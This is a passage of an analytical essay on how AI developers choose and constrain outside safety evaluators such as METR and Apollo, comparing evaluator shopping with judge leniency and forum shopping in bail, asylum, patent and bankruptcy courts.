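OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than the one Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

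This last restriction could matter a lot. An evaluator can use data and documents to answer the questions it already has, but employees can tell it which questions it has missed. An employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and can get formal statements about things they have learned informally. It added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators when no one was forcing it to, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

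The main constraint at Anthropic has been redaction. METR's agreements with the company changed over a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after feedback without altering any conclusion.

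On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

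The public saw a smaller share of the key evidence under the better terms because METR had seen much more. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on extensive private data. Deeper access therefore informs the evaluator more than the public. METR reduced this gap by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see that evidence cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

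METR's presence at both companies gives its staff an unusual opportunity to learn how two competitors handle the same risk. It also gives them information that each company would like to have about the other, so both have a legitimate reason to control what METR publishes. But a developer can use the same right to redact to hide either a trade secret or an embarrassment, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which.

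### Whether the evaluators are independent

Some critics think that better contract terms cannot solve the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. The comparison with bank supervisors fails on that last point, because supervisors get their power from the state and a bank cannot remove them, while METR is inside Anthropic with Anthropic's agreement.

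As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if held to the same standard.

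*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how money and careers connect AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good) and the evaluators that belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations the paper discusses, had previously worked for OpenAI, a university centre with effective altruist funding and a philanthropic fund. Two of the evaluators OpenAI chose are also connected, as a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

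Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the full details. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups funded by charities with oil money. He expects the reply that individual donors have given up their stakes or that former employees have sold their shares, but says his objection concerns the structure and whether the public can be expected to trust it.

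METR refuses donations from developers' employees, but this answers only part of the objection. Bak-Coleman is also concerned about people who have invested in those companies, and about charities that pass money from donors to evaluators. But a map of connections cannot establish that any finding was wrong or that anyone softened it. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them learned their trade at the companies, so excluding everyone with such a connection would leave even fewer evaluators.

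METR's published findings are better evidence of whether it will criticise a developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

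Anthropic kept working with METR after that review and gave it much deeper access five months later. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, another uncomfortable finding for Anthropic.

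This record counts against the charge that METR only tells developers what they want to hear. But METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in both reviews, so the record does not show what would happen if Anthropic had to choose between delaying a valuable model and publicly rejecting its evaluator's judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers a partial answer to the critics in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists could reach their own conclusions instead of having to trust the evaluator's judgement. The scientists could also notice which evaluators were too friendly, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring those evaluators.

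Cotra's proposal would be a good check on an evaluator chosen by the developer because it works whatever the evaluator's motives, but it requires the developer to allow publication. Six weeks after her essay, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that outsiders would have needed to check METR's most important conclusions. If such redactions continue, readers will again have to ask who the evaluators are and who picked them.

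### Selection rules in law and policy

A law can require a developer to use an evaluator but still let the developer choose which one. Most of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed do this, or deal only with who is qualified to be an evaluator.

**The White House accord.** Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Anthropic describes it, commits companies to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The companies have picked their own partners. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four evaluators as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators and not another, so signatories evidently accept both arrangements. A company could replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one and still say it had kept its pledge.

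**Illinois.** SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The developer hires its own auditor, which ordinarily means it also pays. Unlike under the embedded agreements, a developer will not be able to end outside scrutiny by declining to invite anyone, but it can look for a different auditor each year. Listed companies in the United States can also change their financial auditors, but securities rules require them to disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar duty for AI developers would not prevent evaluator shopping, but it would make it easier to see.

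The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They appoint the evaluators themselves, and the Code creates no separate fund to pay for the work. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

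The exception for a failed search is understandable when evaluators are so scarce, but it gives developers an incentive to offer unattractive terms. A developer that offers little money or time, or strictly limits publication, is less likely to attract a suitable applicant. A developer that disliked its last evaluator's findings could also appoint a different one for its next model.

California's SB 813 provides for the voluntary designation of independent verification organisations, and Connecticut's pilot allows for up to five. Both schemes give government a role in deciding who is qualified, so a state could limit how lenient a developer's evaluator is by refusing to designate organisations that would approve anything.

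Designating IVOs does not determine which one reviews which developer. Suppose a developer can choose among five designated IVOs and pays the one it chooses. It can pick the most lenient, and switch to another if dissatisfied. Each IVO would then have a reason to avoid becoming known as the strictest. If each of the five covered a different field of risk, a developer would have no alternative within a field, but a single IVO would hold all the designated authority there.

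Congress could override some of these state rules. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act has already prompted a rival draft bill from a developer, Anthropic. The draft leaked, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz objects, among other things, to how much state law the draft would have displaced. If a federal law displaced Illinois's audit requirement before 2028 without a similar replacement, developers there would again be free to decide whether to have an outside auditor.

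## How much an outcome depends on who reviews the case

Choosing an evaluator benefits a developer only if another evaluator would have reached a different finding about the same model. There are few chances to check this in AI, because two outside organisations rarely answer the same question about the same model. Courts and government offices have much better records for studying how much outcomes depend on the reviewer.

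In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who received their cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 per cent of convicted defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6 per cent. The same study described an experiment in which more than a hundred mathematics teachers marked one exam and gave it scores from 28 to 92. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025), a guide for researchers, describes both results and counts at least 136 studies that have used differences between reviewers to measure the effects of the reviewers' decisions.

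The teachers all marked the same exam, so the differences in the scores came from the teachers. Trial judges almost never decide the same case separately, so researchers have to compare judges' decisions in different cases.

### Measuring leniency

Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, over many cases, it averages out even differences missing from the case files, such as how remorseful defendants seem. If some judges work at weekends and others on weekdays, assignment only has to be random within each group for researchers to compare the judges in that group. If assignment is random, facts recorded before the hearing, such as a defendant's age or charges, should not predict which judge the defendant gets, and researchers can test this.

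The comparison can fail if some judges specialise in certain kinds of case, or if a party can pick its judge, as patent owners could by filing in Waco, Texas. AI evaluation has both problems, because evaluators specialise and developers choose them. An evaluator with many reassuring findings may be lenient or may have received safer models.

Researchers usually measure a reviewer's leniency with a leave-one-out rate, the share of cases the reviewer approved, excluding the case at hand. If reviewer *j* decided *n* cases, including case *i*, the measure for that case is:

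$$L_{ij} = \frac{\text{approvals by } j \text{ in all cases except } i}{n - 1}$$

Suppose a reviewer approved seven of ten cases. The reviewer's leniency for each case is the approval rate across the other nine, which is 6/9 (67 per cent) for an approved case and 7/9 (78 per cent) for a rejected one. If the case itself were included, its own result would count as evidence of the reviewer's leniency. A reviewer with only one case would then have a leniency of either 0 or 100 per cent, which would always match that case's result.

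When a court gives a judge a whole shift of cases at once, researchers leave all of them out of the measure, because people arrested on the same day may have something in common. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) recommends a more elaborate version of the measure that avoids bias when a study has many reviewers or control variables.

### From leniency to the effect of a decision

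Differences in leniency also let researchers estimate how a decision affects people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants before trial and a strict judge releases 40. Later, 50 of the lenient judge's defendants are convicted, compared with 58 of the strict judge's. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to 8 fewer convictions, so release lowered the chance of conviction by 8/20, or 40 percentage points, among the defendants the judges would have treated differently.

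Measuring the gap in leniency requires only random assignment and enough cases. The estimate of 40 points requires two more assumptions. The first is exclusion, which means that the judge affects the later outcome only through the decision being studied. Exclusion fails if lenient judges also appoint more public defenders, since a good lawyer could prevent a conviction too. The second is monotonicity, which in its strict form means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Monotonicity fails if a judge who is lenient overall is unusually harsh on drug offences.

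*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) introduced a way to test both assumptions together. The test can be pictured as a graph with a point for each judge, showing the judge's release rate and the share of the judge's defendants who are later convicted. If the assumptions hold, the points should lie on a smooth curve, apart from random variation. Two judges with the same release rate should have about the same conviction rate, because they would release the same people. The curve also cannot be too steep, since releasing one more person can prevent at most one conviction.

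A study that fails the test may still give a useful estimate, because Frandsen and colleagues showed that a weaker form of monotonicity can be enough. For each defendant, the judges who would grant release must be at least as lenient on average as those who would refuse it, but a stricter judge may still release a defendant whom a more lenient judge would not. Research on panels of judges, which Chyn and colleagues summarise, suggests that the strict form often fails and the weaker form fails much less often. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) points out that the test leaves some relevant information in the data unused, so passing it is not conclusive either.

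Monotonicity would also matter when ranking AI evaluators, because a single leniency score is informative only if the evaluators roughly agree on which models are more dangerous. An evaluator that was strict about cyberattack and lenient about deception could have an ordinary average score, but a developer that knew this could invite it to test for deception and avoid it for cyberattack.

### Bail judges

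Chyn and colleagues apply these methods to 91,282 cases before 146 bail judges in Miami-Dade County, Florida, from 2006 to 2014. The judges took weekend shifts in rotation, and each handled at least 200 cases. Defendants' recorded characteristics strongly predicted whether they were released before trial, but did not predict how lenient their judge was. This suggests the rotation assigned cases to judges almost at random.

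A defendant's chance of release was only about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's estimated release rate on other shifts was 10 points higher. Each judge had worked a limited number of shifts, so luck explained much of the apparent difference between judges. The record of an AI evaluator that had reviewed 10 or 15 models would be even harder to interpret.

The choice of judge mattered most in minor cases. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, an estimated 28 per cent faced a felony charge and 5 per cent a violent one. Among all defendants, the figures were 52 and 21 per cent. The AI equivalent would be a model near a danger threshold. Most evaluators would presumably pass a very weak model and flag an extremely capable one, so a developer would gain most from choosing its evaluator when the evidence was borderline.

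Release lowered these borderline defendants' chance of conviction by an estimated 43 percentage points, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 83. Almost all of them would have been convicted if the judge had detained them. A likely reason is that people in jail on minor charges accept plea deals instead of waiting for a trial.

The Miami data failed Frandsen and colleagues' test at the 1 per cent level. Judges with similar release rates had defendants with different conviction rates, so the judges must have differed either in whom they released or in something else they did. Chyn and colleagues therefore rely on the weaker assumptions. They found no evidence against weaker monotonicity, but they could not check exclusion in the same way because they had no data on the judges' other decisions.

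### Asylum judges

The largest reported gaps come from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions by asylum officers and appeal bodies. It compared reviewers in the same office who had each considered many applicants from the same country, so differences in local caseloads or in the dangers applicants face in their home countries can't explain the gaps.

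GAO's *Asylum* (2016), from the audit agency of the US Congress, used statistical controls to estimate how the same representative applicant would fare before different judges. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a non-profit data project, gives the highest and lowest grant rates in individual courts over about six years.

| Source | Comparison | Grant rates or gap |
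|---|---|---|
| Ramji-Nogales and colleagues | Two Miami judges, Colombian applicants | 5% and 88% |
| Ramji-Nogales and colleagues | Officers in one regional asylum office, Chinese applicants | From 0% to 68% |
| GAO | Different judges, applicants who had come forward themselves | Gap of 47 points |
| GAO | Different judges, applicants who first claimed asylum in court | Gap of 57 points |
| TRAC | Lowest and highest judges in San Francisco | 4.8% and 97.1% |
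| TRAC | Lowest and highest judges in New York City | 2.6% and 92.4% |

The gap between the most extreme judges exaggerates how much a typical pair would differ. If 24 identical judges each decided 50 cases, with an even chance of granting each one, luck alone would typically put their highest and lowest grant rates about 28 points apart. The 83-point gap in Miami is too large to be luck alone, and half of that court's judges were more than 50 per cent above or below its average rate for Colombians. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* gives a more representative figure for 2016, when the gap between the highest- and lowest-denying judges in the median court was 56.8 points.

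GAO's estimates are the most conservative in the table because they adjust for factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependants. But GAO had no data on the facts and merits of each claim. If some judges received weaker claims in ways the records did not show, part of the remaining gap between judges would be due to differences in their cases. Such differences can have a large effect. For example, judges granted asylum to applicants with legal representation 3.1 times as often as to those without it in the first of GAO's two groups, and 1.8 times as often in the second.

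The whole system can also become stricter. According to TRAC, the national grant rate fell from 38.2 per cent in August 2024 to 19.2 per cent in August 2025. By June 2026, after the government had replaced many of the judges, the denial rate was 94 per cent, TRAC reported that August. A judge who had served mainly in the earlier years would therefore look more lenient than a newer colleague, even if both would have decided any given case the same way.

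Such a change can also make judges agree more often without making them more accurate. Two judges who each grant only 6 per cent of cases can disagree on at most 12 per cent of them. If all AI evaluators adopted the same very strict or very lenient standard, they would also agree most of the time, whether or not the standard was sensible.

### Disability and patent examiners

Government examiners who decide technical claims resemble AI evaluators in some ways more than judges do. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched applicants for US disability benefits to the examiners who handled their claims. They estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants the initial decision depended on the examiner, with a strict one refusing them and a lenient one accepting them.

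The marginal group's employment rate would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefits. The effect ranged from zero for people with more severe impairments to 50 points for those with less severe ones.

*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that more experienced patent examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and were more likely to grant a patent. They may have been better at recognising good applications, or they may have searched less thoroughly. Similarly, the most established AI evaluator may not be the strictest.

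Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, used differences in examiners' leniency to study patents on human genes. Which examiner an applicant drew could decide whether a gene was patented, but they found that, on average, a patent had no important effect on later research and product development involving the gene. Similarly, an evaluator's leniency matters for safety only if its finding changes what the developer does, such as whether it releases the model or which safeguards it uses.

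### What a gap between reviewers does not show

Suppose one reviewer approves 90 per cent of cases and another approves 70 per cent of comparable cases. If both reviewed the same 100 cases, they would disagree on at least 20. They would disagree on exactly 20 if the lenient reviewer approved every case the strict one approved.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 cases, and the lenient one rejects 10 while the strict one rejects 30. They disagree on 20 cases if the strict reviewer also rejects all 10 that the lenient one rejects, and on 40 if they reject entirely different cases. Approval rates alone therefore only narrow the disagreement to between 20 and 40 per cent. By the same reasoning, two reviewers who each approve 80 per cent could agree on every case or disagree on 40 per cent of them, so the choice of reviewer can matter even when approval rates are similar.

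The gap also does not show which reviewer is right. If 90 of the 100 cases deserve approval, the strict reviewer wrongly rejects at least 20, and if 70 do, the lenient reviewer wrongly approves at least 20. Both could be wrong, for example if only 50 cases deserve approval. Making everyone follow the average reviewer would remove the gap and make results more consistent, but perhaps not more accurate.

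Chyn and colleagues use a simple model of a bail judge to explain why reviewers differ. The judge estimates the probability that a defendant would commit a crime or miss the trial if released, and orders detention if it reaches a threshold:

$$\tau = \frac{b}{a + b + c}$$

Here *b* is the weight the judge gives to the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved, *a* is the weight given to the harm of releasing someone who misbehaves, and *c* is the weight given to the benefit of correctly detaining such a person. If one judge sets *a* at 2 and the others at 1, the threshold is 25 per cent. If another sets *b* at 2 and the others at 1, it is 50 per cent. The first judge would detain a defendant whom the second would release, even if they had the same information and both thought the risk was 40 per cent.

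Judges can differ in leniency, in what information they have and in how well they interpret it, and their approval rates alone do not show which of these explains a difference between them. The same is true of AI evaluators. A regulator could reduce differences in leniency by setting a common threshold, but reducing differences in skill would require better tests, more time or more skilled staff.

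Later events can help show which reviewer judged better, but the evidence is incomplete. A court can see what released defendants do, but not what detained defendants would have done. Similarly, if a developer withholds a model because of an adverse finding, nobody learns what would have happened after its release. If the developer releases a model and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse the model yet.

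### Too few models to measure leniency

Now suppose the two reviewers are AI evaluators that have each reviewed 20 comparable models. One approves 18 and the other 14, which gives the same rates of 90 and 70 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.12$$

The measured gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 12. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44 points, so the evaluators might have the same standards, or the true gap might be twice as large as the measured one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 20-point gap, each evaluator would need to review about 59 models. At AISI's past rate of about 15 a year, that would take almost four years.

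The institutions with better data also require more cases per reviewer. Chyn and colleagues excluded bail judges with fewer than 200 cases, and TRAC requires at least 100 asylum decisions before it publishes a report on a judge. Its 2026 series omits 217 recently appointed judges who had not decided enough cases. An AI evaluator that reviewed ten models a year would need ten years to reach TRAC's minimum, and would probably have replaced most of its staff and all of its tests by then.

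If both evaluators tested the same 20 models, there would be no doubt about whether the models were comparable. Compared with testing separate models, the standard error would fall to about 9 points if the evaluators disagreed as little as possible, but rise slightly, to about 13 points, if they disagreed as much as possible. More importantly, people could examine each disagreement and look for its cause, even with far too few models for a reliable average.

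If a single evaluator reviewed every model, its decisions could appear consistent because no other evaluator was in a position to disagree. An approval rate of 90 per cent might mean that most models were safe or that the evaluator was too lenient, and there would be no second rate to compare it with. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some of the same banks, which allows their judgements to be compared. A similar arrangement for AI models would be a partial solution, but it would also require a second reviewer.

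### Disagreement among AI experts

A few frontier models have had more than one outside evaluator for the same kind of risk, but the evaluators usually ran different tests. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra were more worrying than Apollo's on misbehaviour and than Irregular's on cyberattacks. The tasks and starting conditions differed, so this does not show that Apollo or Irregular was more lenient.

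In a fair comparison, two organisations would assess the same version of a model, with equal access and time, and answer the same question, such as whether the model meets the developer's Critical threshold. Any disagreement would come from interpretation if they used the same test results, but it could also come from differences in their ability to find dangerous behaviour if each ran its own tests. Using both methods would help to show how much of the disagreement came from leniency and how much from skill.

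Some evidence about expert judgement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study that recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 safety research proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed with researchers from the other pair 49 per cent of the time. Agreement was 68 per cent when the researcher whose preference was being checked reported strong confidence, and 83 per cent when that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, though fewer than 20 comparisons met both conditions.

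The study's main estimate of human agreement, 77 per cent, comes from 92 comparisons selected for strong confidence and a large difference in score. For many of these comparisons, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. A more usual measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92. Both figures describe relatively clear cases, and the experts barely agreed across the full range of proposals.

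Experts who agree 77 per cent of the time may be right more or less often than that. If every comparison has a correct answer and two experts make independent mistakes equally often, each must be right about 87 per cent of the time to agree that often. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each could be right much less often.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. More care and time could fix many of these problems. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how future AI systems would behave, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. These disagreements would be harder to remove. AI evaluators face similar questions when they decide what a test result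 implies about a real attack or a future model.

The study probably overstates how much professional evaluators would disagree. A reader of *TASTE* calculated in a comment that each proposal got only about ten minutes of reading and discussion, while an outside evaluation usually lasts days or weeks. The researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialism. Choosing between two research ideas is also more subjective than checking whether a model broke into a computer network. The results are more relevant to the later step of deciding how dangerous the model is, which requires predictions that tests cannot settle.

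## What happens when the reviewed party can choose its reviewer

Assigning cases at random gives every party the same chance of getting a strict or a lenient reviewer, so neither side gains an advantage from the difference. If parties can choose, they can avoid the strict reviewer, and both reviewers may find that leniency brings them more work. For nearly four years, American patent owners could choose their judge by filing in Waco, Texas, and economists have measured how they used that option.

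### How patent owners chose their judge

The United States has 94 federal trial courts, called districts, with more than 600 judges. Each district writes its own rules for assigning cases. Most districts have several divisions with separate courthouses, and some divisions have only one or two judges. The plaintiff picks the division when filing. In 1988, Congress stopped requiring a connection between a case and the division where it is filed (Brennan Center, *Judge Shopping, Explained*, 2025). Unless the district has a stricter rule, a plaintiff can therefore choose a particular judge by filing in a division where that judge is the only one.

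Waco and Austin are both in the Western District of Texas. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that patent owners could sue an American company only in its state of incorporation or in a district where it had infringed the patent and had a regular place of business. Practically every large technology company has an office in Austin, so patent owners could sue most of them in the Western District and select Waco, about 100 miles from Austin.

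Alan Albright had worked as a patent lawyer in Austin for almost two decades when he became a judge in September 2018. He chose Waco for his chambers. He was the only district judge there, so he received every civil case filed in the division.

Albright told patent owners that he wanted their cases. *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025) describes his speeches at patent law conferences, appearances on law firms' webcasts and talks at dinners hosted by patent valuation companies. In October 2019 he gave an association of patent lawyers a presentation on why they should file their next case in Waco, according to Courthouse News' *The rise and fall of a Texas patent court*.

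The campaign worked. Albright's predecessor had handled 44 patent cases in 16 years. Anderson and Gugliuzza found in *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (2021) that the Waco division received five patent cases in 2016 and 2017 combined and nearly 800 in 2020. The Western District's share of all US patent cases rose from 3 per cent in 2018 to 24 per cent in 2021, according to *Chief Judge of Western District of Texas Changes Waco Patent Case Assignment*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. Albright alone handled 23 per cent of US patent cases that year. By July 2022 he had received more than 2,500.

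Patent owners had reasons to like his court besides the welcome:

- **Early trials.** His standard schedule aimed for a trial about 18 months after the first case conference. A company accused of infringement can also ask a board at the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the patent, and that board invalidates patents much more often than courts do. But it commonly refuses to review a patent if a trial will come first, so Albright's schedule protected patents from this challenge.
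- **Few early dismissals.** Many software patents fail because they cover an abstract idea that nobody can patent. In his first three years, Albright denied every motion to end a case on such grounds.
- **Few transfers.** He usually refused to send cases to other districts. Between October 2020 and the end of 2022, a federal appeals court used an extraordinary procedure to overturn his refusals in more than 20 cases. Over roughly the same period, all the other federal appeals courts combined did this once in a dispute over venue.

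Patent owners could still lose at trial, but these practices made it harder for defendants to end a case cheaply, which gave them more reason to settle.

Patent owners had selected Albright, so his cases may have differed from other judges' cases. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love therefore compared cases that courts had assigned at random. Albright's cases still had relatively early trial dates, and their defendants were less likely to argue that the patent covered something unpatentable, so at least part of the difference came from the judge.

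### How many cases choice moved and how many it created

*Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation* (Helmers and Love, 2025) estimates what would have happened without Albright. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. The subtraction is meant to remove any general growth or decline in patent litigation, which a simple comparison of filings before and after his arrival would count as part of his effect. For example, if filings rise by 30 in one court and by 10 in similar courts, the estimated effect is 20. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

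The first comparison was between the Western District and all other districts. After Albright arrived, the Western District received about 122 more patent cases per quarter than the comparison predicted, or 1,341 more over the 11 quarters to June 2021.

Some of these would have gone to another court if Albright had not been available. To count them, Helmers and Love looked up where each company sued in another district was incorporated and had offices. This told them which cases the patent owner could legally have filed in West Texas. Albright could not have attracted the ineligible cases, so they show how the eligible ones would probably have changed without him. Relative to the ineligible cases, eligible filings fell by 0.899 per quarter in each of 89 other districts:

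$$\text{moved} \approx 0.899 \times 11 \times 89 \approx 881$$

$$\text{new} = 1{,}341 - 881 = 460$$

Helmers and Love call the 881 moved cases the venue decision effect, because they concern where patent owners filed, and the 460 new cases the filing decision effect, because they concern whether patent owners filed at all. The moved cases were about 10 per cent of all US patent cases in the period, and the new ones about 5 per cent.

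In Waco, about a third of the increase in cases consisted of lawsuits that nobody would have brought without the chance to choose this judge. These new cases are the more important result, because people who debate judge shopping usually treat the number of cases as fixed and ask who should hear them.

The estimate of 460 new cases is imprecise. The confidence interval for the number of moved cases runs from about 555 to 1,206, so if the total of 1,341 is right, the number of new cases could be anywhere from about 135 to 786. Helmers and Love estimated 540 new cases when they used only the 46 busiest districts, where they could classify companies more reliably.

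The design could also mistake a moved case for a new one. Suppose a patent owner planned to sue a company with no Texas office, but instead sued a different company with an office in Austin to get Albright as the judge. The study would count the Waco case as new, even though the total number of lawsuits was the same. Helmers and Love think this was rare, because the patent owner would have to find a new company to accuse as well as a new court.

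Most of the increase came from non-practising entities, which enforce patents without trying to make products from them. They filed 85 per cent of the additional cases in the Western District and 321 of the 460 new ones. Small and medium-sized firms that had bought their patents were especially active. Helmers and Love estimate that the 321 lawsuits cost the accused companies at least $200 million.

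Cases before Albright were also 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to settle before any substantive ruling on the patent. One would expect this if his procedures gave patent owners more leverage. But the settlements are confidential, so nobody can check whether defendants settled because the claim was strong or just to avoid the expense of a trial.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped fund the study. Such companies are frequent defendants in patent cases and were among Albright's main critics. The funding gives little reason to doubt the filing counts, since they come from court records and Helmers and Love published their data. It matters more for their interpretations, such as their doubts that the additional lawsuits did any good.

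### The defence of Albright's court

Many lawyers thought patent owners chose Albright because he was good at the job. For *Patent Lawyers*, Curriden (2022) interviewed 19 patent lawyers, two-thirds of whom represented companies on both sides of patent disputes. The interviews took place just after the district began assigning Waco's patent cases at random in July 2022, and 17 of the lawyers opposed the change. They described Albright as efficient, even-handed and expert, and valued his standing orders, which let both sides predict how a case would proceed.

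These lawyers know the court well, but they also have a stake in it, because a busy patent court gives work to lawyers for both sides. The companies that pay them might see it differently.

Albright's record gives the defence some support. Patent owners won 11 of his first 21 jury trials. He had overseen 55 patent trials by the time he left the bench in 2026, and the two sides had won nearly equal numbers, according to Law360's *How Did Litigants Fare In Judge Albright's 55 Patent Trials?* Curriden also reports that Albright ruled for defendants on more than 90 per cent of motions for summary judgement, which are requests for a judge to decide an issue without a trial.

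However, only about 2 per cent of Albright's cases ended in a trial (55 trials from some 2,500 filings). Both sides tend to settle when they can predict the winner, so the cases that reach a jury are often close, and these might split evenly even if the judge's procedures favour one side. The trial record suggests that his juries were not biased, but it is little help in judging how his court treated defendants who settled because reaching a jury would have cost too much.

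Helmers and Love accept that choosing a judge can make litigation more predictable and allow judges to specialise, which may help everyone in a technical field. But only the plaintiff chooses. Gugliuzza and Anderson argue that a court competing for cases will design its procedures to attract plaintiffs, and will shift more of the litigation costs and the harm from mistakes onto defendants.

### Bankruptcy courts

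Bankruptcy provides better evidence for the benefits of choice. A large American company that files for Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises its debts, can often choose between courts in several states. Companies that file outside their home state most often choose Delaware.

Antill and Bellon (2026), in *The Real Effects of Bankruptcy Forum Shopping*, studied about 16,000 bankruptcies of companies based in Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, which border Delaware. They used the fact that companies closer to the Delaware court are more likely to file there, because a direct comparison would be misleading if the companies that chose Delaware were healthier to begin with. Within each state, employment growth before bankruptcy was similar for nearer and more distant companies. Distance therefore works rather like the random assignment of a lenient judge, because it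 pushes some companies towards Delaware for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

Antill and Bellon found that filing for bankruptcy in Delaware made liquidation much less likely, kept more workplaces open and increased later employment. Creditors without collateral also seemed more likely to recover something. Delaware's advantage disappeared when Antill and Bellon accounted for whether companies that filed elsewhere were assigned judges with similar results to Delaware's, so the benefit seems to have come from the skill of Delaware's judges.

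Ellias (2018) analysed market data in *What Drives Bankruptcy Forum Shopping?* and found that investors could predict bankruptcy outcomes better in New York and Delaware than elsewhere. He found no evidence that these courts favoured senior creditors, who are repaid first and often influence where a company files.

These results challenge the view that choice always leads to leniency. But a company that picks Delaware picks a court with several experienced judges, whereas patent owners in Waco picked an individual judge. Shopping has also taken large bankruptcies away from the most experienced courts. In a comment on Credit Slips' *Judge Shopping in Bankruptcy* (2021), the law professor Adam Levitin observes that companies were filing in Houston, Corpus Christi, White Plains and Richmond rather than in Manhattan and Delaware, where judges had plenty of experience with big cases.

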